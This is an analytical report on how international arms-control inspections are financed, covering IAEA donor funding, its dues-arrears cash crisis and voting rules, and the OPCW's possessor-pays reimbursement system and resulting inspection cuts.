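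| Year | Estimated yearly cost (€ million) | Part from donors (€ million) | Donors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 100 percent |
| 2017–2019 (planned) | 9.2 | 4.0 | 43 percent |
| 2023 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 44 percent |
| 2024 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 46 percent |
| 2025 | 10.4 | 4.6 | 44 percent |

More than half of the cost moved into the regular budget in 2017, and the rest was still with donors eight years later. The part that moved also put pressure on other inspections, because the regular safeguards budget rose by only €4.3 million that year, from €135.0 million to €139.3 million. If the agency spent the planned €5.2 million on Iran, the amount left for all other safeguards work was

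139.3 − 5.2 = €134.1 million

This was €0.9 million less than in 2016, even before inflation.

Money was not the only difficulty, since the agency could not hire experienced inspectors as quickly as donors could pay for them. Hibbs reports that it set up a team of 70 professionals for Iran, including 45 inspectors, and was about 20 inspectors short worldwide in mid-2016. It planned to move 18 experienced inspectors to the team from other parts of the department, according to GAO's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016). Inspectors in Iran also spent more time in the field, about 110 days a year compared with the usual 80. A full team of 45 would have worked

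45 × 110 = 4,950 inspector-days a year

At the usual rate, this would take 62 inspectors.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Funding Inspections Under the Iran Deal* argued that the additional staff and equipment could cost two or three times what Amano had requested. The agency's estimate was only 13 percent higher by 2025, but this doesn't settle whether he asked for too little, because Iran stopped allowing many of the checks in February 2021. After Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors lost access to every facility except the Bushehr power plant, where APLN described inspections as continuing in September 2026.

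The work that donors paid for never had secure funding. In August 2023 the agency had pledges to cover about nine more months, and in August 2025 it had enough for five months. The board had authorised verification of the deal only "subject to the availability of funds". Ordinary safeguards inspections are a legal obligation, but a lack of donations could have ended some of the extra checks that the deal required.

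### Equipment that needs a donor

Japan, the only country that cost more to inspect than Iran in 2016, is building a plant called J-MOX that will make reactor fuel from uranium and plutonium. The IAEA has to prepare a way to inspect the plant, and this work will cost €3.4 million in 2026. The regular capital budget provides €1.0 million, and the other €2.4 million has to come from voluntary contributions.

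This is the only safeguards project that gets money from the regular capital budget in 2026. The agency also wants €8.4 million to maintain and replace safeguards equipment and other assets, and €0.3 million to prepare for underground stores of used fuel. The regular capital budget covers €1.0 million of the €12.1 million that safeguards projects need.

Donors have paid for much more expensive projects. The best-funded is a reserve of low-enriched uranium that countries can buy for their power stations if their usual supply fails. It is meant to limit the spread of nuclear technology by giving countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, but it is not part of safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service, donors gave $150 million to set up the reserve and run it for 20 years. The United States gave $49 million, and the rest came from other member states and the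 Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation.

The donors to the fuel bank paid for 20 years in advance, whereas safeguards equipment has to be replaced repeatedly. A donor may also prefer funding a new project that carries its name to buying replacement cameras. If so, the regular budget should cover replacements first and leave new projects to donors. In 2026, however, the regular budget's only capital money for safeguards goes to a new plant.

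### The case against relying on donors

The IAEA's voluntary income can fall while its spending commitments remain. A government can cut its contribution from one year to the next, but an agency can't dismiss and replace trained staff that easily. In 2024, the IAEA's voluntary cash income fell but its salary costs rose by €50.5 million, partly because it had more posts that depended on voluntary money, according to its financial statements.

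However, gifts can arrive much faster than an increase in the regular budget. Iran and the other governments signed their nuclear deal in July 2015, and full verification began in January 2016. Members would have had to reopen the 2016 budget to pay for it from their dues. Donors covered the first year instead, which gave the agency time to move part of the cost into the 2017 budget. Dues are not fully reliable either, since some of the largest payers send them late.

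In its 2026 plan, the IAEA asks support programmes to become "sustaining" donors that pay for an area such as training or laboratories over several years. This would solve much of the problem if governments agreed, but some may have joined partly because there is no annual commitment.

John Carlson and John Tilemann, writing for APLN, also worry that donors gain too much influence over the agency's priorities. The agency has some protection against this because it writes the list of needs itself, ranks them before donors see them and can decline a gift. But it cannot make donors pay for its top priorities. The 2026 list labels every item by subject to help donors find what interests them, and they are free to choose items outside the top 17.

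National support programmes give the IAEA considerable technical help, which it would still need even if members ended the budget freeze and its budget grew slightly. Inspectors have to practise at real nuclear sites, which belong to governments or companies. National laboratories have specialists and instruments that the agency would need years to build up.

Carlson and Tilemann's concern that voluntary funding can weaken the agency's international character is harder to answer. Hibbs similarly argued that if the United States visibly paid the bill for the agency's work in Iran, other members could see non-proliferation as the concern of a few rich countries with nuclear weapons. Cost-free experts also raise doubts about neutrality at the individual level, because a specialist who expects to return to a government job may not want to displease that government. According to GAO, the agency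 planned in 2016 to use such experts to help cover staff shortages in safeguards work in other countries while experienced inspectors moved to Iran.

The range of donors is somewhat reassuring, because the United States, Russia and China all have support programmes and no single alliance provides all the help. However, the amounts given matter more than the number of donors, and the United States has been the dominant donor.

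### Has a donor changed a result?

Carlson and Tilemann, Hibbs, and GAO give no example of a donor changing a verification result. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because outsiders see little of what inspectors find. Hibbs reports that the agency told members it could not disclose most of its data from Iran once sanctions had been lifted. A biased judgment could be hard to detect under those conditions.

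Later events in Iran provide a limited test of donor influence. The United States, the agency's largest donor, withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018, but the agency kept verifying Iran's commitments in the same way for another year, until Iran began to abandon them. The main donor's opposition to the deal did not stop the work, though this doesn't show whether donors influenced any individual finding.

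Donors are more likely to affect where the agency inspects. The Iran deal drew experienced inspectors away from other countries when the agency was already short of them. Some officials from member states told Hibbs that this might be lowering the quality of safeguards judgments, and that the agency's routine reports would not reveal it. Their suspicion is plausible but undocumented. A donor could weaken inspections in one country by paying for more in another.

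### Do gifts keep the regular budget down?

The Iran deal partly supports APLN's account, in which governments hold down the regular budget and pay separately for what they value. Members agreed to move more than half of the cost of verifying the deal into the regular budget, but they did not raise the safeguards budget enough to cover it. The 2026 capital budget is further evidence, since it has no money to replace safeguards equipment that the agency says it needs.

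Members would not necessarily pay higher dues if the agency refused gifts. Many have no support programme and would still object to a larger bill, and developing countries would still want more money for technical aid in return. The agency could lose the voluntary money without getting higher dues to replace it. A more practical approach would be to accept gifts for new work but set a date for moving any permanent cost into the regular budget. The agency did this for part of the Iran work, but ran into difficulty because the budget did not grow to match.

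### Money from outside governments

The agency has also considered asking companies and foundations for help. Around 2015, a working group from 17 countries, organised by the Partnership for a Secure America, made ten recommendations for attracting such donors, which World Nuclear News summarises in *IAEA could benefit from non-state funding, says report*. The group said the agency had little experience of raising money and only a loose framework for accepting it from private donors. It wanted the Director General to form a fundraising team of company executives and to set clearer measures of what donations achieved. Its proposals covered technical aid and nuclear security, which protects nuclear material from theft and sabotage, but not safeguards.

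The agency's January 2026 plan does extend the idea to safeguards. The safeguards department is exploring a fund, or similar arrangement, through which companies could give money, services or equipment for innovation projects. It also invites universities, foundations and non-governmental organisations to work with it.

Private donors would widen the group that pays, but companies would bring a conflict of interest that most foundations would not. Nuclear companies are obvious candidates to give money or equipment, but the agency inspects many of their plants. A common fund could reduce this conflict if donors had no say over individual projects, but companies may then be less willing to give because they could not choose the technology their money developed.

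## Late and withheld dues at the IAEA

Donors rarely pay for inspectors, so the IAEA can't use donations to replace missing dues. Its approved budget was about €442 million in both 2025 and 2026, but so much of the money came late that the agency nearly ran out of cash. APLN blames the wealthiest members, above all the United States and China, whose dues make up about 45 percent of the budget, or roughly €110 million a year for the United States and €88 million for China.

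### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

In his September 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Rafael Grossi told members that the agency's stability depended on timely payment and that some dues for the year were still unpaid. By November he was describing a "serious liquidity situation", according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). All EU members had paid their dues for 2025 and earlier years. A machine-written summary by AllMind, apparently of Grossi's November statement, puts the overdue dues at roughly €135 million, but this figure is unconfirmed.

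The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) gives a firmer figure of €124.2 million still owed by members, and calls the increase "unprecedented". The EU describes the amount owed as nearly a third of the dues for 2025, though it is closer to 28 percent. The figure comes from a discussion of the 2025 accounts, so it almost certainly excludes dues for 2026.

The EU did not say how much of this each country owed. If the United States had paid nothing for 2025, its €110 million would explain nearly nine-tenths of the total. That is what happened at the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), another body in the UN system, which collects dues in both euros and dollars. FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025) shows that China paid €30.3 million for its share of 15.256 percent. The full euro bill and the US share of 22 percent were therefore

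30.3 / 0.15256 = €198.6 million

198.6 × 0.22 = €43.7 million

On 31 December 2025, the United States still owed FAO €43.7 million, all of its euro dues for that year. The €29.1 million it paid FAO during the year must have gone towards older debts, of which €14.6 million remained. China owed FAO nothing. If both countries treated the IAEA the same way, the United States owed most of the €124.2 million.

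APLN reports that Grossi told the board in June 2026 that the agency had cash only until mid-August, and that without significant payments soon it would be unable to meet its legal obligations. United Nations (2026) used the phrase "legal obligations" that month for staff costs, contracts, leases and other bills already incurred, and Grossi probably meant something similar. But the IAEA is also legally required to carry out safeguards, which it can't do without paying its inspectors.

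The IAEA did not close in August. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes an inspection at Iran's Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September and a board meeting on 18 November. The UN's deadline also moved in 2026, from July to mid-August and then to the end of August. Such deadlines are forecasts that depend on which payments a body expects, and a single large payment can postpone them. In early September, Carlson and Tilemann described the IAEA's crisis as ongoing.

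### How an approved budget runs out of cash

Suppose the IAEA spends its €442 million evenly over the year and every member except the United States and China pays in full on 1 January. The agency then has 55 percent of its money:

442 × 0.55 = €243.1 million

It spends €36.8 million a month, so this lasts

243.1 / 36.8 = 6.6 months

and the cash runs out on 20 July. The working capital fund delays this only slightly. For many years the agency kept the fund at about €15 million, and at €1.2 million a day that pays for 12 days. The table applies the same method to other cases.

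| Dues not paid | Cash runs out | With a €15 million fund |
|---|---|---|
| United States only (25 percent) | 1 October | 14 October |
| China only (20 percent) | 19 October | 1 November |
| Both (45 percent) | 20 July | 2 August |
| Both, and the other members pay half of their dues only on 1 July | 11 April | 23 April |

The third case gives a date close to Grossi's mid-August warning, but his actual position was more complicated. More than half of the members had not paid by June, which made it worse, but the agency may also have collected old debts or started the year with some cash. The last case shows that small payers matter too, because even if they pay eventually, the agency could run out of money first.

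Cutting spending late in the year doesn't help much, because salaries and benefits cost about €27 million a month. In the third case, the agency would have €22.1 million left on 1 July, enough for 18 days of normal spending, or 25 days if it paid only its staff. Even if it had paid only its staff since 1 January, its money would run out at the end of September. To save more, it would have to cut staff or their pay.

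### Earlier shortages

The United States has withheld money from the IAEA over a political dispute before. In September 1982, fifteen months after Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States walked out, suspended its participation in the agency and withheld its funding. It returned in 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

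More often, American money has been late because the US financial year starts in October and Congress often approves the spending later still. If every other member paid on 1 January, their dues would last until almost exactly the start of the US financial year. This may help explain how the agency coped with late American payments for decades. It is much less able to do so now that China, whose dues are about a fifth of the budget, also pays late.

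The agency faced a similar cash shortage in September 2023. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reports that members owed more than €200 million and that 44 percent of them, including the major donors, were behind on their dues. Grossi said that in a month he would be unable to pay salaries or keep the lights on. He thanked the US ambassador for letting the agency "use some money in a creative way" to get through that month, which probably meant using money the United States had given for something else. The only similar case he could name was in 1995.

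The sum in 2023 was larger than the €124.2 million in the 2025 accounts, but it was less serious in one respect, because a September total includes dues for the current year that members may still pay by December. Most of the 2023 debt was probably such current-year dues, since the EU would hardly have called €124.2 million unprecedented if more than €200 million had still been unpaid at the end of 2023.

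### Slow payment and deliberate withholding

In September, a government waiting for its parliament to approve its dues looks the same as one that has decided not to pay. Withholding becomes apparent later, when the government lets its debt grow from one year to the next or asks for something in return.

China seems to pay its dues late rather than withhold them. It had paid the UN everything it owed up to the start of 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026). The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026) reports that by July China owed the UN's regular budget about $430 million, but that the UN's controller said it usually pays in instalments and would probably send part of the money within months. China's clean record at FAO in 2025 is consistent with this. But paying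 in instalments can leave an agency without cash in the summer, and APLN says that both China and the United States have increasingly failed to pay the IAEA on time.

The American debt is a mixture of the two. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without paying the UN for the second half of 2024, so the debt began before the present policy. The Trump administration then refused to pay the UN at all, without formally saying whether it ever would. According to The Spokesman-Review, the United States owed the regular UN budget nearly $2.2 billion by January 2026. Its share of that year's budget was

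0.22 × $3.45 billion = $0.76 billion

The debt therefore equaled almost three years of dues, including the 2026 dues, which had only just become payable. A late vote in Congress doesn't explain a debt of that size.

The United States later paid a fraction of what it owed, and in August 2026 it was preparing to send the UN $725 million, according to a Reuters report cited by TASS, the Russian state news agency. This was less than a fifth of the more than $4 billion the UN said it was owed, a total that probably includes peacekeeping. The US government says it owes much less.

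The IAEA has its own budget, so non-payment to the UN doesn't prove that the United States was deliberately withholding its IAEA dues. The FAO accounts suggest that the United States was paying about a year late, which is slower than usual but not a complete refusal. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026), published on 20 October 2026, provides more direct evidence. It describes reported limits on US money for two leading non-proliferation agencies, presumably the IAEA and the OPCW. The State Department had said that both directly advanced American security and economic interests.

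### The case for withholding, and the reply

American critics of the UN, mostly Republicans, have long called it wasteful, liberal and ineffective. President Trump has said it has great potential but fails to keep the peace. In January 2026 he ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies that he said wasted taxpayers' money or undermined American independence. The IAEA was not among them, but the same distrust could affect how quickly the United States, its largest contributor, pays its dues.

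Grossi, who was running for UN secretary-general, expressed some sympathy for this view in August 2026. TASS quotes him as saying that the UN had to restore trust with the United States and the other large contributors, which he said agreed in private with much of the American criticism. He said it was not illogical for a country that pays 22 to 25 percent to question an institution when it dislikes how the institution is going. In the same answer he said that members are obliged to pay their dues and should do so. As a candidate he had good reason not to offend the United States, so his sympathy is weaker evidence than his statement that members must pay.

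The legal argument against withholding dues is that members accept the duty to pay when they join and can argue for a smaller budget before it is adopted. The United States has done this successfully for decades through the Geneva Group. Withholding gives one member a second chance to reduce a budget that all members have already approved.

The complaint about waste also applies less easily to the IAEA than to the UN as a whole. The auditor gave the agency's 2025 accounts a clean opinion, and G77 (2026) notes that staff costs were still within the Director General's limit of 75 percent of the operational budget. Neither fact proves that the agency spends its money well, but members had already frozen its budget, so a payer that wanted spending restraint had largely got it.

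Carlson and Tilemann call the delays "bullying behaviour" and warn that they could influence the agency's programmes and priorities. They give no example of this from the present shortage. The 1982 dispute is a better illustration, because the United States wanted something specific that the agency could provide. The IAEA can't resolve a dispute over general dissatisfaction with the UN system in the same way, since it can't reform the rest of the system.

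### Keeping a vote while owing money

The two-year limit on arrears comes from Article XIX of the IAEA's Statute (IAEA, 2024). Dues for the current year don't count towards it, so a member that stops paying altogether can still vote for two years.

The table follows a country that owes €110 million a year and stops paying at the start of 2025. It assumes that the country pays only the minimum each time it needs to recover its vote.

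| Date | Arrears | Can it vote? | Smallest payment to recover the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | €110 million | Yes | None needed |
| 1 January 2027 | €220 million | No | €1 |
| 1 January 2028 | €330 million (less €1) | No | €110 million |

From 2028 the country has to pay about one year's dues every year. The agency's income returns to normal, but the agency never recovers the missing €220 million. The country needs its General Conference vote only in September, so it can wait until just before the meeting to pay.

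The agency makes this easy to plan by publishing a list a few days before each conference. The list, such as the IAEA's *Situation des contributions financières à l’AIEA* (2025), names the members that have lost their vote and gives the minimum each must pay to avoid the sanction. Carlson and Tilemann say the sanction has so far been enough to deter prolonged default. Some members still appear on the list, so it hasn't deterred all of them, but Carlson and Tilemann are probably right about the large payers.

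Under the UN's version of the rule, Venezuela had lost its vote in the General Assembly by January 2026 over a debt of $38 million. The United States, which owed nearly 60 times as much, could still vote because the rule compares a country's debt with its own dues.

On the regular UN budget alone, the United States owed about $2 billion in July 2026. The limit is two years of its dues, or about $1.52 billion, so it will need to pay something to stay under it. Paying $725 million would reduce the debt to about $1.28 billion. This is only an illustration, because the UN also counts peacekeeping dues, and there is no evidence that the United States chose $725 million to stay under the limit.

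### Effects on the agency's work

Despite the shortage, the IAEA used 99.8 percent of its regular budget in 2025, 1.6 percentage points more than in 2024, according to the European Union. This figure compares spending with the approved budget rather than with cash received. The agency probably covered the shortfall in cash by drawing on its reserve and earlier balances and by delaying payment of some bills, which would have left it with less cash for 2026.

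By June 2026 the IAEA had made savings, including on staff benefits. The European Union attributes the savings to the frozen budget, though they also conserve cash. It supported bringing benefits into line with any changes across the UN system but said the agency must still be able to recruit and keep good staff. In February, the G77, which represents developing countries, said that budget measures should not harm technical aid or reduce the participation of experts from those countries.

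Carlson and Tilemann warn that uncertain funding forces an agency to reschedule or sometimes abandon planned work, but they name no safeguards work that the IAEA has postponed. They say the IAEA carries out almost 3,000 field verification activities a year, while the agency reported more than 3,000 for 2024. Both figures are rounded, so the difference is not evidence of a cut. If the agency did postpone work, it more likely delayed equipment, software or training than inspections, and outsiders would take longer to notice those delays.

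The largest gap in inspections is in Iran. According to IAEA (2026), the agency stopped all field verification there in February 2026 because of the war, and had resumed only a routine inspection at Bushehr by early June. In November, JNS reported that Iran would not let inspections resume until the American military threat ended. Full payment of dues would not have given inspectors access to the other Iranian sites.

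### Would a larger reserve help?

Members began discussing a larger working capital fund during the shortage. In November 2025 the EU was waiting for Grossi's proposal. By February 2026 the secretariat had given members options, and in May they discussed an increase alongside the 2027 budget.

The fund would have to grow from €15 million to about €110 million to cover a US payment that arrived on the last day of the year, or to €199 million if China's was equally late. Members pay into the fund in proportion to their base rates, so raising it to €110 million would require about €24 million from the United States and €71 million from everyone else. Much of the money would come from members that already pay on time, and the United States might pay its share late too.

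The UN normally has to return unspent money to its members, which makes it harder to keep enough cash. In June 2026 the General Assembly changed this rule for a four-year trial, according to The Straits Times. A similar change would have done little for the IAEA in 2025, when the agency left only 0.2 percent of its regular budget unspent. That was about €0.9 million, less than it spends in a day.

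## Who pays for chemical weapons inspections

At the IAEA, all members pay towards inspections in every country. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, by contrast, a country that holds chemical weapons pays the OPCW for checking them, and all members share the cost of other inspections. This arrangement helped push the OPCW into deficit in its early years, and in both 2001 and 2002 the OPCW carried out only about two-thirds of its planned inspections.

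### What the convention requires

Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes each state pay for destroying its own chemical weapons and for the OPCW's costs of verifying their storage and destruction. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) already included this rule. Article V applies the same rule to plants that once made chemical weapons, which a state must destroy or convert to peaceful use. *From Paper to Reality* (Kelle 2007) calls this the "possessor pays" principle.

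| What the OPCW inspects | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Stored chemical weapons and their destruction (Article IV) | The state that holds them |
| Former weapons production plants (Article V) | The state that has them |
| The chemical industry (Article VI) | All members, through their dues |
| A suspected violation, at another member's request (Article IX) | All members, unless the request was abusive |

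The OPCW's Executive Council can make exceptions for the first two kinds of inspection. It can excuse a state from paying the verification costs. It can also reduce the OPCW's own checks when states already verify each other's weapons under a separate agreement. That agreement must be consistent with the convention and give enough assurance that the states are complying, and the states must keep the OPCW fully informed. All members then pay for the OPCW's remaining checks according to the UN scale.

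Under Article IX, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the requesting state abused this right. If it did, the Council examines whether that state should bear any of the cost. A state that makes an honest mistake should therefore not have to pay. No member requested a challenge inspection in 2024, according to OPCW (2025).

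### How the OPCW works out the bill

The convention doesn't define the cost of verification, and the countries with the largest stockpiles wanted a narrow definition. During the negotiations in 1988, the Soviet representative divided the future organisation's spending into administrative expenses, which included personnel, and operational expenses for verification on a state's territory. Kelle reports that other members later feared Russia would use this distinction to avoid paying inspectors' salaries. Members reached a provisional compromise in May 1997, when Russia was absent, and a temporary one for the 1998 budget.

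OPCW's *Costs of Verification Under Articles IV and V* (1998) sets out the lasting rules. The OPCW averages the yearly base salaries of the members of a typical inspection team, then divides by 365 to get the daily rate per person. In 1998 the typical team had seven members: a leader, five other inspectors of two grades and an assistant.

The state pays this rate for each inspector-day, meaning one inspector working for one day. It also pays for a fixed amount of planning and report-writing by two team members:

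- For a storage or production site, two people plan for three days and write for two, which adds 10 inspector-days.
- For a destruction site, two people plan for two days and write for two, which adds 8.

Suppose seven inspectors spend five days at a storage site. The 1998 decision gives no amounts, so this example assumes an average salary of €100,000, flights at €1,000 each and a daily allowance of €200. It also assumes that the state refunds travel and allowances.

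inspector-days: (7 × 5) + 10 = 45

daily salary: 100,000 / 365 = €274

salaries: 45 × 274 = €12,330

flights: 7 × 1,000 = €7,000

allowances: 35 × 200 = €7,000

total: €26,330

Dividing by 365 greatly lowers the daily rate because nobody works every day of the year. Other members proposed dividing by the number of working days, but the large possessor states refused. With 220 working days, the daily rate in this example would be €455 and the total bill €34,475, which is €8,145 more than the inspected state pays under the current formula. The OPCW must cover that difference from its common budget. If the inspected state were the United States, it would pay 22 percent of the difference through its dues and still save about €6,350.

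The formula also leaves out most of an inspector's year. For an inspector who spent 80 days in the field, the usual number at the IAEA, it would cover only 80/365 of the salary, or 22 percent, plus the small allowance for planning and reports. The common budget would pay for the inspector's training, leave and remaining office work.

The fixed allowance matters most for short visits. In the example, it accounts for 10 of the 45 days billed. If the same team spent six weeks at a destruction plant, only 8 of the 302 inspector-days billed would be for planning and reporting.

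### Budgeting for income that did not arrive

The OPCW had to estimate its income from these bills a year ahead, using the possessor states' plans for destroying their weapons, which were too optimistic. The US State Department said that together the plans overstated destruction, and therefore the need for inspectors, by 30 percent or more. When a destruction plant opened late, the OPCW had fewer inspections to bill for, but it had already counted the income in its budget.

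The figures below come from GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002) and are in 2001 dollars.

| Year | Income in the budget ($ million) | Amount the OPCW billed ($ million) | Billed as a share of the budget figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 72 percent |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 51 percent |
| 2000 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 65 percent |
| 2001 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 72 percent |
| Total | 23.5 | 15.1 | 64 percent |

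By the end of 1998, the OPCW had collected only $0.2 million of the $5.9 million it had billed. Most of the rest arrived eventually, and by the end of 2001 the OPCW had collected about 80 percent of everything it had billed. The United States and Russia often paid several years late because both governments had trouble finding a budget to pay from and getting the money approved.

The OPCW was partly at fault because it sent some bills late and others with mistakes, and states withheld payment until it corrected them. But Kelle (2001) argues in *Implementation on a Low Flame* that better billing could not solve the whole problem, because even a prompt refund came only after the OPCW had paid for the inspection.

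In the first years, underspending elsewhere in the budget covered the gap. By 2000 the other programmes were spending all their money, and the OPCW ran a deficit of more than $2.8 million that year. The OPCW had budgeted for $1.8 million more in reimbursements than it billed, which could explain nearly two-thirds of the deficit. The rest came from counting on dues from 30 members that had not paid for at least two years, and from underestimating staff costs after the OPCW had moved many posts to higher grades.

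The OPCW was short of cash at the end of 2000, according to the *Audited Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2002). Its general fund held €2.0 million in cash and deposits, although members had already paid it €7.3 million in advance, so it had in effect spent some of the next year's money. A year later, states still owed it €2.9 million for weapons inspections, slightly more than the €2.7 million in unpaid dues on its balance sheet, although dues were a far larger source of income, at about €55 million a year.

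### The inspections cut in 2001 and 2002

In January 2001 the OPCW's Director-General, José Bustani, warned the Executive Council of a serious cash shortage and a likely deficit of €6 million to €7 million for the year. He then cut inspections and assistance to member states. The 2001 figures come from GAO and the 2002 figures from OPCW (2003).

| Year | Type of inspection | Planned | Carried out | Share carried out |
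|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Chemical industry | 132 | 75 | 57 percent |
| 2001 | Weapons-related | 161 | 125 | 78 percent |
| 2001 | All | 293 | 200 | 68 percent |
| 2002 | All | 307 | 210 | 68 percent |

GAO gives a lower figure of 264 planned inspections for 2002, perhaps because the OPCW had already reduced its plan. The OPCW had carried out only 90 by late June and did another 120 in the second half of the year. Extra money may have helped, since six members had given about $397,000 by June and the United States was providing $2 million.

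The OPCW cut industry inspections most, even though much of the missing income was for weapons inspections. It must keep inspectors at every working destruction plant, and it did so throughout 2002. It could more easily postpone industry inspections, and because nobody reimburses it for those, each one it cancelled saved the full cost. Some of the missing weapons inspections may not have been due to lack of money, since delays in destroying weapons also reduced the need for them.

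At the end of 2002, about 4,600 industrial sites were open to inspection. Inspecting each site once would take 61 years at the 2001 rate of 75 visits a year, compared with 35 years at the planned rate. The OPCW doesn't visit all sites equally often, but the cut weakened industrial inspections, which were already infrequent.

The OPCW also cut its spending on international cooperation by a third in 2001, to about $2 million, and stopped hiring from 2000 to 2002. It planned to leave 33 posts empty in 2003, including 22 in inspection and verification.

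Some large contributors objected to the cuts but also resisted a bigger budget. According to Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament, the British ambassador and other major contributors visited Bustani in February 2001 because they were concerned about the reduced verification programme. In April a British representative joined a similar visit to press for better financial controls and a revised budget for 2002. The secretariat had first asked for a 24 percent increase, then lowered its request to 4.3 percent, which most Council members reportedly accepted. But the United States and Germany objected, and members approved 2.8 percent, which Kelle describes as a cut after inflation.

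The large contributors had reason to distrust the OPCW's budgeting, but the United States also helped cause the shortage. In June 2002 it owed $1.4 million of the more than $2 million still unpaid for weapons inspections.

The OPCW then began to reduce its estimates of inspection income by 30 percent, and it stopped counting on dues from members in arrears when it planned its spending. It also decided to count bills sent in the last two months of a year as income for the next year. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, the secretariat asked members to let it spend late reimbursements from 2001 in 2003. Members approved a budget of €68.5 million for 2003, an increase of 10.7 percent.

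### What an industry inspection costs

The OPCW publishes the number of inspector-days for each type of industry inspection but not the cost of a visit. An estimate can start from its verification budget for 2026 and the 3,530 inspector-days it worked in 2024:

€33.2 million / 3,530 = about €9,400 per inspector-day

This figure covers the staff who check countries' declarations, equipment and other support, so it is much higher than an inspector's pay. It also combines data from two different years. The table applies it to the 200 industry inspections of 2024. The convention's three schedules group chemicals by how relevant they are to weapons and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 is the most sensitive group.

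| Type of site | Inspections | Inspector-days | Inspector-days per visit | Estimated cost per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 20.8 | €196,000 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18.0 | €169,000 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 9.8 | €92,000 |
| Other chemical plants | 137 | 1,141 | 8.3 | €78,000 |
| All | 200 | 2,223 | 11.1 | €105,000 |

An additional visit costs much less, because the OPCW already has the inspectors and support staff. The OPCW budget decision for 2026 and 2027 provides for 31 more industry inspections in the second year than in the first, and €963,235 more for verification. If the whole increase were for these visits, each would cost about €31,000. Some of it may cover higher pay or prices, so the true figure could be lower.

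Cancelling one visit saves an inspectorate perhaps €31,000, not the average cost of €105,000, because it still has to pay its staff. To save a given amount in the middle of a year, it therefore has to cancel about three times as many visits as it would if each cancellation saved the full average cost.

### Less income as the stockpiles disappeared

Reimbursements were never a large part of the OPCW's income. The $2.6 million it billed in 2001 was about 5 percent of a $54 million budget, although weapons sites took 81 percent of inspector-days in the following year. A rough calculation gives the share of the cost that possessor states paid. According to GAO, staff took about 75 percent of the 2002 budget, and about 60 percent of posts were for inspection work. If inspection staff cost the same as other staff, those working on weapons inspections cost

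$54 million × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.81 = $19.7 million

The bills covered about 13 percent of that amount. This figure is probably too high, because the bills also included some expenses other than salaries.

The income then shrank as countries destroyed their weapons. The OPCW expected €1.09 million from all possessor states in 2018 and about the same in 2019. For 2027 it expects only €187,155.

US payments did not fall as smoothly. The Congressional Research Service gives the following amounts for inspections of American weapons and production sites.

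| US financial year | Payment (€) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3,500,000 | Paid |
| 2019 | 352,000 | Paid |
| 2020 | 972,000 | Paid |
| 2021 | 2,000,000 | Estimate |
| 2022 | 2,000,000 | Request to Congress |

The payment fell by 90 percent in one year and nearly tripled the next, even though the United States still had weapons to destroy throughout. The 2018 payment was more than three times what the OPCW expected from all countries that year, so it may have included older bills. The amounts depended partly on when bills arrived and when Congress provided the money, so they are a poor guide to how many weapons were left.

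The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. From 1997 until then, the OPCW verified the destruction of 70,494 tonnes of the most dangerous declared weapons. It still visits a few sites, including a plant in the United States that is destroying leftover waste and two converted factories in Libya. Its inspections of destruction plants and former production plants took 188 inspector-days in 2024, compared with 7,654 for weapons-related inspections in 2002.

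Members pay for industry inspections through their dues, so the number of inspections did not fall when this income did. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, up from 75 in 2001.

Some states still owe money for inspections of chemical weapons stockpiles that have since been destroyed. OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) attribute its financial problems in recent years partly to late and unpaid bills for weapons inspections, along with late dues. In November 2025, members again urged states to immediately pay what they owed for these inspections. But new inspection bills are now too small to explain much of the OPCW's cash shortage in 2026.

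### Should the inspected state pay?

The argument for making possessor states pay is that most members never had chemical weapons and had no reason to pay for checking those of the United States and Russia. The rule also ties income to destruction, which is a temporary task. When destruction ended, most of the inspections that possessor states paid for ended too, and members didn't have to negotiate a new way to share the cost.

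In principle, the rule also rewards a state for destroying its weapons quickly, because the inspection bills then stop sooner, but the effect was probably negligible. Kelle points out that the disputed sums were tiny compared with the cost of destruction, so no government would have changed its schedule to save them. Yet the same governments argued over them for more than a year and then paid late, which harmed a small organisation.

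Findlay worried that charging states for nuclear inspections would make them resist extra visits. Kelle describes a different response to the chemical weapons rule. The United States and Russia tried to lower the price of each inspection. Any cost they kept off the bill moved to the common budget, where the possessor states paid only a fraction of it. A treaty that charges inspected states should therefore settle the formula before inspections begin, when governments don't yet know exactly how much they would save by changing it.

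Billing in advance would solve much of the timing problem. The inspected state could pay an estimate based on past inspections at the start of the year and settle the difference afterwards. In 2002 the United States considered paying inspectors' salaries in advance. A separate reserve for weapons inspections would also have helped, because late refunds would then have had less effect on industry inspections. Neither measure would work if a government refused to pay. The UN could take the cost of inspecting Iraq from Iraqi oil money, but the OPCW has to bill states and wait for them to pay.

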